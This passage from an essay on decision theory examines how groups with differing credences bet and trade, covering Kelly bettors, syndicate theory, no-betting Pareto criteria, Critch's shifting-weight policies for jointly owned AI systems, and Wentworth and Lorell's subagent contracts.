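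This weakens the argument from the two bets to Elga's conclusion about credences, but it doesn't make refusing the money sensible. How serious the mistake is depends on what the agent knew. Sud thinks Annie would not be irrational to refuse both bets if she hadn't been told the second was coming, even though she would have done better to take both. A unanimity committee in that position isn't being foolish either. A committee that knows about both offers and could easily hold one binding vote on them doesn't have that excuse.

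### Where the dispute stands

In July 2026 Vasco Grilo shared Elga's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum and said that he agreed with it. In the comments, Michael St Jules gave an argument much like Sud's. An agent who refuses Bet A might end up refusing both bets. The agent has no other decisive reason to accept or refuse A, so it should accept. St Jules at first compared this to keeping a commitment, but then corrected himself, because the agent needs only backward induction, which means predicting its later choices and working back from them. Grilo objected that imprecise credences are supposed to allow either answer to Bet A. St Jules replied that they allow either answer when A is offered alone, but need not when the agent knows that B will follow.

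Another commenter, Evan LaForge, treated the two offers as one choice between accepting only A, only B, both or neither. Accepting neither is worse than accepting both, so a rational agent rules it out and picks one of the others. Chandler's point is an objection to this, since nobody offers the agent all four options at once. LaForge answered that rational agents do not change their minds without new information, and he acknowledged that this brings his view close to the sequence rule.

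St Jules's version avoids that problem, but it works only for agents who are unsure what they will do next. Sud had noticed the same weakness in his own rule. If Annie is certain that she will accept Bet B, she runs no risk of refusing both, and it seems harsh to insist that she accept A as well. Neither commenter's argument helps Ann and Bob, because Bob knows that Ann will veto B after A, and he is not undecided about holding A alone, which he expects to lose $5.

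Some arguments for imprecise credences also do not start from betting. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that we should sometimes suspend judgment about whether one outcome is more likely than another, less likely or exactly as likely. If so, we may have no idea whether our actions make the distant future better or worse. Grilo welcomed Elga's argument partly because he thought it removed the similar worry that there might be no impartial reason to prefer any action to any other.

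Elga's argument does not directly answer the case of the stranger with the toothpaste and the jellyfish. It shows at most how a rational person must bet, and an onlooker still has no reason to prefer a credence of 0.54 to one of 0.18. St Jules complained that people who insist on exact probabilities often have to choose numbers only because they came to mind. Sud mentions readers who accept Elga's demands on choice but doubt that practical problems can show what anyone ought to believe.

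A committee can more easily keep the two questions apart, because it can agree on a price without agreeing on an opinion. If it valued a $1 ticket on H at 50 cents, it would accept Bets A and B and refuse C and D, while Ann still thought H improbable and Bob still thought it probable.

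## Betting inside the committee until it has one price

Ann and Bob could settle on a price of 50 cents by trading with each other. The bookie's profit from the any-member committee comes out of the 60-cent gap between Ann's and Bob's prices for a $1 ticket on H. If Ann sold Bob the ticket for 50 cents, each would expect to gain 30 cents and the bookie would get nothing.

To bet with each other, Ann and Bob need separate money, because moving a dollar within a shared account makes neither of them richer. Suppose each has a private account of $100 and cares only about its balance. Both will find out whether H is true, and neither can influence it. How many tickets they trade, and at what price, depends on how the value of an extra dollar changes with their wealth. Economists describe this with a utility function, which assigns a value to each level of wealth.

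### Logarithmic utility

For someone with logarithmic utility, doubling her wealth is always worth the same, whether she goes from $50 to $100 or from $100 to $200. A gambler who maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth follows the Kelly criterion, which makes wealth grow as fast as possible over a long series of bets.

Someone with wealth w and credence r who buys q tickets at price p will have w + (1 − p)q dollars if H is true and w − pq dollars if it is false. She stops buying when the expected benefit of a little more of a ticket equals its expected cost:

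r(1 − p) / (w + (1 − p)q) = (1 − r)p / (w − pq)

Solving for q gives w(r − p) / (p(1 − p)). If her credence is below the price, q is negative and she sells. Purchases must equal sales, so w(r − p) must sum to zero across the traders, which happens when p is the average of their credences, weighted by wealth. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves this for any number of bettors.

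Ann and Bob start with $100 each, so their probabilities count equally and the price is 50 cents. Bob buys 120 tickets (100 × 0.3/0.25) from Ann for $60. If H is true, Ann ends with $40 and Bob with $160, and if H is false, the amounts are swapped. If Ann had started with $300, the price would have been 35 cents.

The derivation treats Ann and Bob as price-takers, who decide how much to trade at the going price and don't haggle over it. This fits a large market better than it fits two people in a room, where Ann might hold out for 60 cents. The derivation also assumes that Ann doesn't lose confidence when she sees how eager Bob is to buy. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that, in theory, a rational bettor facing rational opponents should defer entirely to the market price. But the theorems behind this advice assume that everyone starts from the same prior, and Ann and Bob don't.

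After the trade, an extra dollar if H is true is worth 0.8/160 to Bob, and an extra dollar if H is false is worth 0.2/40. Both equal 0.005, so his price for a ticket is 50 cents. For Ann the figures are 0.2/40 and 0.8/160, which give the same price. Neither will now sell a ticket to a bookie for 21 cents or buy one for 79. To trade with both, the bookie would have to buy above 50 cents and sell below it.

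The private trade also changes how Ann and Bob vote on the committee's own bets. Suppose they split the committee's gains and losses equally between their accounts. Bet A amounts to selling tickets at 60 cents, and Bet B to buying them at 40. Both members approve A, and then B. Bets C and D amount to selling at 40 and buying at 60, so both members reject them. Under either voting rule, the committee takes the sure $5 and avoids the sure loss.

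Ann and Bob can respond to the same news without having to trade again. Suppose the expert from the earlier example endorses H, which raises Ann's credence to 0.5 and Bob's to about 0.94. Given what each now stands to win or lose on H, both would price a bet on H at 80 cents, which matches the credence that someone with a prior of 0.5 would reach on the same evidence. If Ann and Bob disagreed about how reliable the expert was, their prices would differ and they would have to trade again.

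### How the winner gains influence

If H is true, a bettor with logarithmic utility ends with her old wealth multiplied by r/p, where r is her credence in H and p is the price. Bayes' rule likewise multiplies a hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, divided by the overall probability of the evidence.

We can treat "Ann is right" and "Bob is right" as rival hypotheses, each with an initial probability of 1/2. If H is true, Bayes' rule changes these probabilities to 0.2 for Ann (0.5 × 0.2/0.5) and 0.8 for Bob. Ann then has $40 of the $200 and Bob has $160, the same proportions.

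Suppose Ann and Bob next bet on a second proposition, independent of H, and their credences are again 0.2 and 0.8. Bob now has four times as much money as Ann, so the price is 68 cents. If this proposition is also true, his share of the wealth rises to 94%, and a ticket on a third such proposition costs 76 cents. The price has moved toward the credence of the member who predicted better, although neither Ann nor Bob has changed their mind.

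Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors with fixed, randomly chosen credences, who bet repeatedly on an event with a true probability of 0.5. Over 150 rounds, the price closely followed the event's observed frequency so far. In one run, the event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds. Each bettor's share of the total wealth then matched the probability that a Bayesian who started with a uniform prior over their credences would have assigned to that bettor's credence.

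The market price's predictions also can't be much worse than the best bettor's. Bob's share of the wealth equals his initial share times the product of the credences he gave to the outcomes that occurred, divided by the product of the probabilities the market price gave to those outcomes. His share cannot exceed 100% and he started with half, so the market's product is always at least half of his. This holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes, and a single factor of two hardly matters over hundreds of bets.

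### Exponential utility

Some people's willingness to take a given bet doesn't depend on how rich they are. An exponential utility function, −exp(−x/t) for wealth x, describes them. The number t is their risk tolerance in dollars, and a higher tolerance means larger bets. A trader of this kind stops buying when

exp(q/t) = [r/(1 − r)] / [p/(1 − p)]

The right-hand side compares the odds implied by her credence with the odds implied by the price. The log-odds of a probability x is ln(x/(1 − x)). Taking logarithms shows that she buys t times the difference between the log-odds of her credence and the log-odds of the price. Purchases equal sales only if the log-odds of the price is the average of the traders' log-odds, weighted by risk tolerance.

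Ann's odds on H are 1 to 4 and Bob's are 4 to 1, so if they are equally tolerant of risk, the price is 50 cents again. If each has a risk tolerance of $50, Bob buys about 69 tickets for about $35. If Ann's tolerance were three times Bob's, the price would fall to 33 cents.

The two kinds of utility give different prices when the credences are not symmetrical around 0.5. For credences of 0.3 and 0.9, traders with logarithmic utility and equal wealth settle on 60 cents. Traders with exponential utility and equal tolerance settle on about 66 cents, because averaging log-odds gives more weight to 0.9, which is much further from even odds than 0.3.

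Exponential utility also removes the learning. Winning doesn't make Bob bet more, so the next ticket still costs 50 cents whoever wins the first bet. But the price is now the same whether Ann and Bob trade before or after they hear from the expert. If they first trade after an endorsement, the average of their new log-odds gives a price of 80 cents, as if they had traded beforehand. With logarithmic utility, a first trade after the endorsement would be at 72 cents, the average of their new probabilities, 0.5 and 0.94.

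### Linear utility

If Ann and Bob value money linearly, as in the earlier examples, Ann wants to sell as many tickets as possible at any price above 20 cents, and Bob wants to buy as many as possible at any price below 80. Only the money in their accounts limits them. At 50 cents, Bob can afford 200 tickets, and Ann can cover 200 with her own $100 and the $100 he pays her. One of them ends with $200 and the other with nothing. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) describes two people who bet this way on the price of oil, each of whom loses everything if wrong.

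The 50 cents is just the price at which both accounts run out together, and it would be the same for credences of 0.3 and 0.9. Ann still values another ticket at 20 cents and Bob at 80, and they have stopped trading only because they have no money left to bet. If someone lent them more, the bookie could exploit the gap between their valuations again.

| Utility | Price for credences 0.2 and 0.8 | Price for credences 0.3 and 0.9 | Would both then deal at that price? |
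| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithmic, equal wealth | $0.50 | $0.60 | Yes |
| Exponential, equal tolerance | $0.50 | $0.66 | Yes |
| Linear, equal wealth | $0.50 | $0.50 | No |

Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that someone who repeatedly stakes everything will almost certainly go bankrupt eventually. Either Ann or Bob goes bankrupt after one bet, and the winner sets the committee's price from then on.

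### One price, two beliefs

In the logarithmic and exponential cases, an outsider who saw only the committee's trades might conclude that it had a credence of 0.5 in H, but none of its members has that credence. Ann still thinks H is probably false, and Bob still thinks it is probably true. They trade at the same price because each already has a large bet for or against H. Bob would be much poorer if H were false, so he needs better terms before he will bet more on H.

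The price therefore depends on things that are not evidence about H. Suppose Ann and Bob have exponential utility, with a risk tolerance of $50 each, and jointly own a company that will earn $50 more if H is true. They will have less money if H is false, so an extra dollar is worth more to them in that case, and tickets that pay if H is true become less attractive to both. The price falls from 50 cents to 38, even though neither has changed their opinion about H.

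Caution also affects the price, since many gamblers stake only a fraction of what the Kelly criterion recommends. If Ann stakes half and Bob the full amount, her money counts half as much as his and the price rises to 60 cents. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that she then bets exactly like a full Kelly bettor whose credence is 0.4, halfway between hers and the price. They suggest that such a bettor may be giving the market price some weight as evidence, but a bettor who only feared losing money would make the same trades.

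When members have private evidence, even a price that matches everyone's credence can be badly wrong. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines two people who each draw a ball from an urn of mostly black balls and put it back. Let E be the proposition that the number of white balls drawn is even. If one ball in ten is white and both people draw white, each sees only their own draw and thinks the other probably drew black, so each has a credence of 0.1 in E. Every weighted average of their credences is also 0.1, yet their two draws together make E certain. They would not bet against each other, and both would sell a ticket on E for 11 cents. If they told each other their credences, each could work out what the other had drawn.

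Ann and Bob have no hidden evidence, so averaging their credences doesn't discard any, but the average can't show which of them is right about H. Trading on H gives them a common price only for H. A bookie who offers a bet on a new proposition will still find a gap between their prices unless they have already traded on that proposition too.

### When a group acts like one person

In *The theory of syndicates*, Wilson (1968) asked when a group can have its own utility function and probabilities. He defined a syndicate as a group of people who must make a common decision under uncertainty and share the payoff. He assumed that each member maximises expected utility and that the members share risks efficiently, meaning that no other division of the payoffs would be better for one member without being worse for another, as each member judges it.

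The main condition is that everyone's attitude to risk must change with wealth in the same way. In *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision*, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1989) require member i's risk tolerance at wealth w to be a + bw, where a can differ between members but b must be the same for all. Exponential utility has b = 0 and logarithmic utility has b = 1. In such a group, each member receives a fixed sum plus a fixed fraction of the group's total payoff. If the members agree on probabilities, the group's own tolerance is b times its total wealth plus the sum of the members' a's, and its choices do not depend on how it divides the money.

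If they disagree on probabilities, the sums and fractions can depend on which state of the world occurs. With logarithmic utility and equal wealth, Bob takes 80% of whatever the group has if H is true, and Ann takes 80% if H is false. The group then acts like one person with logarithmic utility and a credence of 0.5. Its credence is the average of theirs weighted by wealth, so dividing the wealth differently would change it. With exponential utility, the group's credence depends on the members' credences and risk tolerances, but not on how wealth is divided.

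Wilson also claimed the converse, that a group whose members disagree about probabilities acts like one person only if its sharing is linear in every state. *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) corrects this claim, since linear sharing is sufficient but not always necessary. An earlier draft, *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1981), gives a counterexample with three members. Two have logarithmic utility and different beliefs, and together they act like one person with the average of those beliefs. The third has square-root utility and already holds that average belief. All three can therefore act like one person, although their shares are not linear. The third member could not form such a group with just one of the other two. Linear sharing is necessary only if the group must be able to split into smaller syndicates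 in any way.

Groups that do not meet the condition can choose in ways that no single person who maximised expected utility would. Pratt and Zeckhauser consider groups that need unanimous consent to leave the status quo, as Ann and Bob's committee does under the unanimity rule. They show that if the members' attitudes to risk do not have the same shape, then from almost any starting point there are gambles that the group would reject separately but would accept if a random draw decided which one it got. Each gamble suits a different member, and the draw gives both members a chance of getting the one they prefer.

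The members of a group that acts like one person may still vote differently. With exponential utility and equal tolerance, Ann and Bob split every further dollar equally whether or not H is true, and they vote alike on every later bet. With logarithmic utility, the 80% rule would make Bob bear $8 of the $10 that Bet A loses if H is true and give him only $3 of the $15 it wins otherwise, so he would veto it. He would approve an equal split. The single credence of 0.5 applies to what the group should do with its total wealth, but the members still have to find a division that both will approve.

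### A bet that creates nothing

With logarithmic utility, Ann and Bob each expect their private bet to add $36 to their own account, for a total of $72. But the bet only moves money between the two accounts, which together hold $200 before and after it, whatever the outcome. It also exposes both of them to a risk that neither had before.

Economists usually defend voluntary trade with the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. Mongin thinks the principle goes wrong when people want the same thing for conflicting reasons, which he calls spurious unanimity. In his main example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its rich neighbour. Some want it because they expect an influx of people and goods to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. Others love the old ways and expect the bridge to add only a little convenience.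 An international organisation would pay for the bridge, but Mongin thinks the residents' agreement gives it no reason to do so.

He argues that an observer needs reasons to rank one option above another, and that a bare preference is not a reason. If the observer may draw only on the individuals' own reasons, and these conflict, the observer has no reason to support or oppose the bridge.

In Mongin's formal version of the case, one person thinks an event more likely than not and prefers the first of two outcomes, while the other thinks the event unlikely and prefers the second. Both therefore favour an act that brings about the first outcome if the event occurs and the second if it doesn't. Ann and Bob fit this exactly, with H as the event, Bob's having the $160 as the first outcome and Ann's having it as the second. Each favours the bet only because they expect the other to lose.

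The same conflict affects attempts to give a group a single set of probabilities. Mongin discusses a theorem about an observer who wants to maximise expected utility and respect every unanimous preference. If the individuals differ in both probabilities and utilities, the stronger form of the Pareto principle makes this impossible, and the weaker form forces the observer to adopt some individual's probabilities or utilities outright. The proof relies on a case of spurious unanimity. Ann and Bob's syndicate avoids the problem only because it ranks total payoffs, not who gets them. If it ranked divisions of the money, at equal wealth it would have to count a dollar for Bob as worth four times a dollar for Ann if H is true, and a quarter as much if H is false.

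Gilboa and colleagues distinguish differences in taste from differences in belief. If one person likes apples and another likes bananas, they both gain by swapping fruit, and neither is making a mistake. If two people bet on the price of oil because one gives a rise a probability of 2/3 and the other gives it 1/3, they cannot both be right. So Gilboa and colleagues add a condition to the Pareto principle. One allocation is better than another only if everyone involved prefers it under their own beliefs and there is also some single belief under which they would all prefer it.

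Ann and Bob's bet fails this no-betting test because Bob's side is worth taking only at a credence in H above about 0.66, and Ann's only at one below about 0.34. The test still allows people who disagree to trade. In one example from the paper that proposes it, a computer scientist gives her start-up a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. An investor gives it only 30% and puts up $1 million for half of a possible $10 million profit. If both held her 90% credence, they would still want the deal, because it moves the risk to someone who can bear it.

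A trade can also begin as insurance and turn into a bet. Suppose Ann would have $160 if H were true and $40 if it were false, and Bob the reverse. If she sold him 120 tickets at 50 cents each, both would have $100 for certain, and this trade passes the test. But Ann thinks H is probably false and Bob thinks it is probably true, so with logarithmic utility they keep trading until she has sold him 240 tickets. Ann then has $40 if H is true and $160 if it is false, and Bob the reverse, so each faces a risk as large as the original one.

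Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, go further and say when a bet makes things worse. They describe a $100 bet between Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, the same Wilson who wrote on syndicates, over whether a pillow had a natural filling. Stiglitz put the probability at 0.9 and Wilson put it at 0.1. They could settle the bet only by cutting the pillow open, and the winner would have to replace it for $50. Each expected to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100, or $35, but together they were certain to lose the $50 cost of the pillow.

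Brunnermeier and colleagues evaluate everyone's welfare using the same belief, and repeat this for every weighted average of the beliefs people hold. An option is worse if it has lower total welfare under all of them, so nobody has to decide whose belief is correct. The pillow bet fails this test. Under Stiglitz's belief, for example, Wilson could give Stiglitz the $80 he would lose on average, and they would still have a pillow.

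Ann and Bob's bet destroys no pillow, so with linear utility it doesn't change their total expected utility on any shared belief. With logarithmic utility it always lowers the total, because the dollars lost are worth more to the loser than to the winner. At a shared credence of 0.5, the bet is as bad for each of them as losing $20 for certain. The no-betting test implies only that the bet isn't an improvement. It doesn't rank keeping the original $100 accounts above the bet, because Ann and Bob both prefer the bet.

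Brunnermeier and colleagues assume that the observer knows somebody's beliefs are distorted, for instance by overconfidence. But Ann and Bob may just have different priors, and if Christensen is right about couples, neither has to be irrational. Gilboa and colleagues admit that their test has no point for anyone who regards probabilities as only a way to represent choices. On that view, Ann's 0.2 can no more be corrected than a liking for apples can. This might suit a subagent whose "credence" only summarizes how it votes, but not a company director who thinks she knows something about a lawsuit. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, also argue that the test may be too narrow for people who do not reason with a single set of probabilities.

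Ann and Bob could reply that their private bet creates value by letting the committee accept Bets A and B and protecting it from the bookie, but the bet carries a lot of risk for a $5 gain. Bets A and B together add $2.50 to each account. With logarithmic utility and a shared credence of 0.5, the committee would need seven such pairs before H was settled to make up for that risk. A binding agreement to accept both A and B would bring in the same money without risking either account, and it passes the no-betting test because a sure gain is worth having at any credence.

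## Contracts, undominated policies and the mixture prior

Ann and Bob can secure the $5 from Bets A and B without private accounts or side bets if they agree in advance on a policy, a plan for answering every offer the committee might receive. Suppose again that both care only about the money in the shared purse and differ only in how likely they think H is. The table lists their four policies for Bets A and B, with Ann's expected value in dollars followed by Bob's.

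| Policy | (Ann, Bob) | Best when Ann's weight is | Matching credence in H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither bet | (0, 0) | never | none |
| A only | (10, −5) | 2/3 or more | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Both bets | (5, 5) | 1/3 to 2/3 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| B only | (−5, 10) | 1/3 or less | 0.6 to 0.8 |

One policy dominates another if every member expects more from it. Taking both bets dominates taking neither, and the other three policies are undominated.

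The last two columns come from weighting Ann's figures by w, between 0 and 1, and Bob's by 1 − w. Taking both bets scores 5 for any w. Taking A alone scores 10w − 5(1 − w), or 15w − 5, and taking B alone scores 10 − 15w. Taking both is therefore best when w is between 1/3 and 2/3. Taking neither always scores 0, so it is never best.

Because Ann and Bob want the same money, weighting their expected values is equivalent to weighting their credences. A committee that gives Ann weight w chooses like a single bettor whose credence in H is 0.2w + 0.8(1 − w). This weighted average of the members' priors is called a mixture prior. Weights from 1/3 to 2/3 give credences from 0.6 down to 0.4, exactly the range in which a single bettor would want both bets.

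### The supporting line

Something similar is true of any set of policies, as long as the committee can choose between them at random. Each policy can be plotted as a point, with Ann's expected value on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical. The committee can reach any point on the line between two policies by tossing a suitably weighted coin, so the reachable points form a convex region, one with no dents or holes. For Bets A and B, the region is a parallelogram with the four policies at its corners.

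For any undominated policy, the points that are better for both members lie above and to the right of its point, and the region contains none of them. A straight line can separate two convex shapes that do not overlap, so some line runs through the policy's point with the region on one side and the better points on the other. The line cannot slope upwards, because it would cut through the better points. All points on it therefore have the same weighted score, w times Ann's value plus (1 − w) times Bob's, for some w from 0 to 1, and no available policy has a higher score. Since the members share a goal, this score is the policy's expected value under a mixture prior.

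Every undominated policy therefore maximises expected value under some mixture prior. Conversely, if a policy has the highest score, no other policy can be better for both members, because such a policy would score higher. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives a proof of this kind for two parties and notes that the results extend to any number.

Without a coin to toss, a committee can have an undominated policy that fits no mixture prior. Suppose it may take only one of Bet A, Bet B and $1. The dollar is worth (1, 1), and neither bet is better than that for both members, so taking the dollar is undominated. But no mixture prior favours the dollar, because A scores higher whenever w is above 0.4 and B scores higher whenever w is below 0.6. With a coin, the committee could toss for A or B, which is worth (2.50, 2.50) and dominates the dollar.

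The proof does not determine which undominated policy Ann and Bob should choose. Taking A alone is undominated, but Bob would reject it because he does better by vetoing everything and getting zero. Ann might instead hold out for a coin toss between A alone and both bets. This is worth (7.50, 0), the most she can get without leaving Bob worse off than he would be with no agreement. Every undominated policy that leaves neither of them worse off than refusing both bets fits a mixture prior between 0.4 and 0.6. Their vetoes thus rule out the more extreme priors, and they must bargain over the policies that remain.

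### How evidence shifts the weights

Ann's and Bob's weights cannot stay fixed once evidence arrives. Suppose they start with equal weights, so the mixture prior gives H a credence of 0.5. The expert from the earlier example is about to endorse or reject H. Ann gives an endorsement a 32% chance, and Bob gives it 68%. Bayes' rule rescales each member's weight in proportion to the probability that member gave to what happened. If the expert endorses H, Ann's weight falls to 0.32 and Bob's rises to 0.68. Ann's credence in H is now 0.5 and Bob's is about 0.94, so the committee's credence becomes 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.94, or 0.8.

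A committee that kept equal weights would have a credence of 0.72 in H after an endorsement and 0.28 after a rejection. Suppose someone will offer to sell it a $1 ticket on H for 75 cents if the expert endorses H, and to buy one from it for 25 cents if she rejects H. With fixed weights, the committee would refuse either offer. Yet before the expert speaks, both members would want it to accept whichever offer comes. Ann thinks there is a 32% chance of an endorsement, in which case she would expect to lose 25 cents on the purchase, and a 68% chance of a rejection, in which case she would expect to gain about 19 cents on the sale. Overall, she expects to gain 5 cents. Bob also expects to gain 5 cents, but he expects the purchase to make money and the sale to lose it. The fixed-weight policy is therefore dominated by a policy of accepting either offer. If the weights shift, the committee's credence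 is 0.8 after an endorsement and 0.2 after a rejection, so it accepts either offer.

### Members who want different things

Critch is mainly interested in parties with different goals and beliefs, such as two nations that share a powerful AI system or a couple who buy a domestic robot. The parties have to agree on a policy for the machine before it starts work. Critch assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

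To find the undominated policies, he imagines a weighted coin toss that decides both how the world works and whose goals count. If it lands heads, the first party is right about the world and the machine should serve the first party's goals. If it lands tails, the same goes for the second party. An undominated policy is then the best plan for a single agent that doesn't know how the coin landed. The machine's observations give it evidence about the coin, so after observations o it should choose the action that maximises

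w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁(U₁ | o) + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂(U₂ | o)

For the first party, w₁ is the starting weight, P₁(o) is the probability it assigned to the observations o, given the machine's actions, and E₁(U₁ | o) is its expected utility given o, by its own beliefs. The machine therefore judges each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and over time gives more weight to the party whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes.

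If both parties have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the machine maximises a fixed weighted sum of utilities, a rule the economist John Harsanyi had recommended. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a later version of Critch's work, presents the theorem as an extension of Harsanyi's rule to people who have different priors and expect to make observations.

In Critch's example, a robot must divide a cake between its two owners. Suppose the owners are Ann and Bob, and each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Ann is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Ann the whole cake when it sees red and gives it to Bob when it sees green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an equal split.

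A robot with fixed weights cannot follow this plan. If Ann's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot splits the cake whatever the colour, and otherwise the same person always gets the whole cake. (At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot could use the colour to break ties, but one owner would never get more than half.) With shifting weights that start equal, red raises Ann's weight to 0.9 and she gets the whole cake.

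When members share a goal, a shift in weights changes only the probability the committee assigns to H. When their goals differ, a member who predicts the world better also gains more influence over what the machine does. The owners would agree to this in advance because each expects to be the better predictor; Critch does not assume that better predictors deserve more influence. He adds that if one person acted on a mixture of such outlooks, a shift in weights might feel to her like answering a moral question by observing the world.

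However, the cake plan is a bet, so it is open to the objections economists raise against bets. Under any belief Ann and Bob might share, its total expected utility is 30, compared with 40 for an equal split. No single belief would lead both to prefer it, because each would need more than a 2/3 chance of getting the cake. It therefore fails the no-betting test of Gilboa and colleagues, and the criterion of Brunnermeier and colleagues ranks it below the equal split. An undominated policy may simply be one that makes every mutually attractive bet.

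Critch regards the theorem as covering only part of a negotiation. A policy that serves Ann and ignores Bob is also undominated, but Bob would rather buy his own robot. The owners may have reasons to misreport their beliefs or exaggerate how good their alternatives are. If Bob has seen evidence that Ann has not, she may also want to learn what he knows before they settle the policy, perhaps in return for giving up some of her weight.

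### The missing Bayesian compromise

A committee with a shared goal can follow an undominated policy by acting like an ordinary Bayesian, who has one set of probabilities and one utility function. Ann and Bob's robot can do this only if one owner's weight is zero. With any other starting weights, the ratio of Ann's weight to Bob's is 81 times higher after red than after green, because red multiplies it by nine and green divides it by nine. The robot therefore values the three ways of dividing the cake differently after red than after green, while an ordinary Bayesian values them the same after either colour.

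Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish proved the general result in 1989. If two Bayesians differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, then under mild conditions the only Bayesian preferences that respect all their shared strict preferences are those of one or the other. The proof assumed that the utility of a prize doesn't depend on the state of the world. In their 1991 sequel, *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, they let utilities depend on the state but required them to be identifiable, and found that a compromise was possible only under very restrictive conditions.

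The robot avoids this problem because its choices depend only on probability multiplied by importance. An observer who saw it give Ann the cake after red could not tell how much it believed she was right and how much it cared more about her when the cake looked red. A committee whose members have different goals can therefore avoid dominated policies, but no one could separate its prior from its priorities.

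### Soares's argument and the pizza contract

John Wentworth argued that a market of traders can be impossible to exploit and still have incomplete preferences, much like the unanimity committee. Nate Soares objected that competent traders would not leave their joint preferences incomplete. Suppose someone offers a pair of traders two deals. In one, the first trader loses a pepper and the second gains two mushrooms. In the other, the first gains three peppers and the second loses two mushrooms. Each deal would make one trader worse off, so the pair refuses both. But if they accepted both, they would gain two peppers overall, and the first trader could give one of them to the second.

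Soares thought the two traders could gain from an agreement even if they couldn't share their gains. Suppose they are equally likely to receive either of two offers: one gives the first trader $1,000,000 and costs the second $1, and the other does the reverse. Both become much richer in expectation if they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes. Soares conceded that the traders would also need some idea of what counts as a fair division.

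Wentworth came to accept this view. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) develops it with an example in which two friends, John and David, share a pizza.

| Topping | Utility for John | Utility for David |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

Someone offers John and David a few chances to replace their pizza with a randomly chosen one, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. No utility function fits these choices, because treating the absence of a preference as equal utility would give all three pizzas the same utility, although the pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete when the agent prefers one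 option to another but has no preference between either of them and some third option.

They propose a contract in which John stops vetoing the swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David stops vetoing the swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose the friends are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy and will receive one offer, anchovy if they have mushroom and pepperoni if they have anchovy. With their vetoes, they keep what they have, which has an expected utility of 2 for David and 1.5 for John. Under the contract, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, which raises David's expected utility to 2.5 and John's to 2.

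If they were three times as likely to start with anchovy as with mushroom, David would have to give way so often that the contract would lower his expected utility from 2.5 to 2.25, and he would refuse to sign. Wentworth and Lorell propose deciding at random, as soon as the contract is signed, whether each veto stands. Here, John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with probability 1/3. They then have anchovy as often as before, but a quarter of the time they have pepperoni instead of mushroom, and each gains 0.25 in expected utility.

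Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract of this kind can improve any strongly incomplete preferences, and that a utility function fits any preferences that are not strongly incomplete. Subagents who keep signing such contracts should therefore end up acting like one utility maximiser. A third party could take a share of the gains for arranging the deal. For example, a broker who offered Ann and Bob's committee Bets A and B as a package could charge almost $5.

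A commenter doubted that a randomised contract would capture every sure gain. Suppose that, on average, the swap from mushroom to anchovy is offered once and the swap from anchovy to pepperoni three times. To keep anchovy as common as before, the contract might again have David give up his veto with probability 1/3. If the friends are then offered each swap once, in that order, they get from mushroom to pepperoni only a third of the time. Wentworth answered that he meant the contract to show only that some improvement exists, and that a different contract might do better.

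The supporting line helps Wentworth's argument here. John and David agree about the chances, so the line gives fixed weights for their utilities. An undominated contract may choose between policies at random, but each policy must have the highest possible weighted score, since otherwise leaving out the weaker ones would raise the average. The friends then act on one complete ranking, whichever policy the contract selects. If David's weight is w, mushroom scores 2 − w, anchovy 1 + 2w and pepperoni 3 − w. Pepperoni ranks above anchovy, and anchovy above mushroom, when w is between 1/3 and 2/3, the same range in which Ann and Bob's committee takes both bets.

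### When the members expect different offers

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their argument assumes the subagents share beliefs about which offers will come, and that without shared beliefs there may be no contract that both find attractive. Suppose Ann and Bob know that they will receive only one offer, either Bet A or Bet B, and neither thinks the choice of offer is evidence about H. If both consider the two offers equally likely, a contract to accept whichever comes is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5, or $2.50, to each.

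But suppose Ann is 80% sure that the offer will be B, and Bob is 80% sure that it will be A. Each thinks they will probably have to give way, so each expects to lose $2 from the contract. Randomising does not help. If Bob gives up his veto with probability x and Ann gives up hers with probability y, Ann's expected gain is 2x − 4y and Bob's is 2y − 4x. These add up to −2(x + y), so at least one of them must expect to lose.

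Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might restore the argument. If Ann and Bob had private accounts, Ann could bet that the offer would be B and collect exactly when the contract costs her money. Bob could take the other side. If extra dollars mattered less to them the richer they were, they could bet until both priced a $1 ticket on either offer at 50 cents, and each would then value the contract at about $2.50. If they valued money linearly, they would still want to bet, but betting would not make the contract more attractive.

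### Foresight without complete preferences

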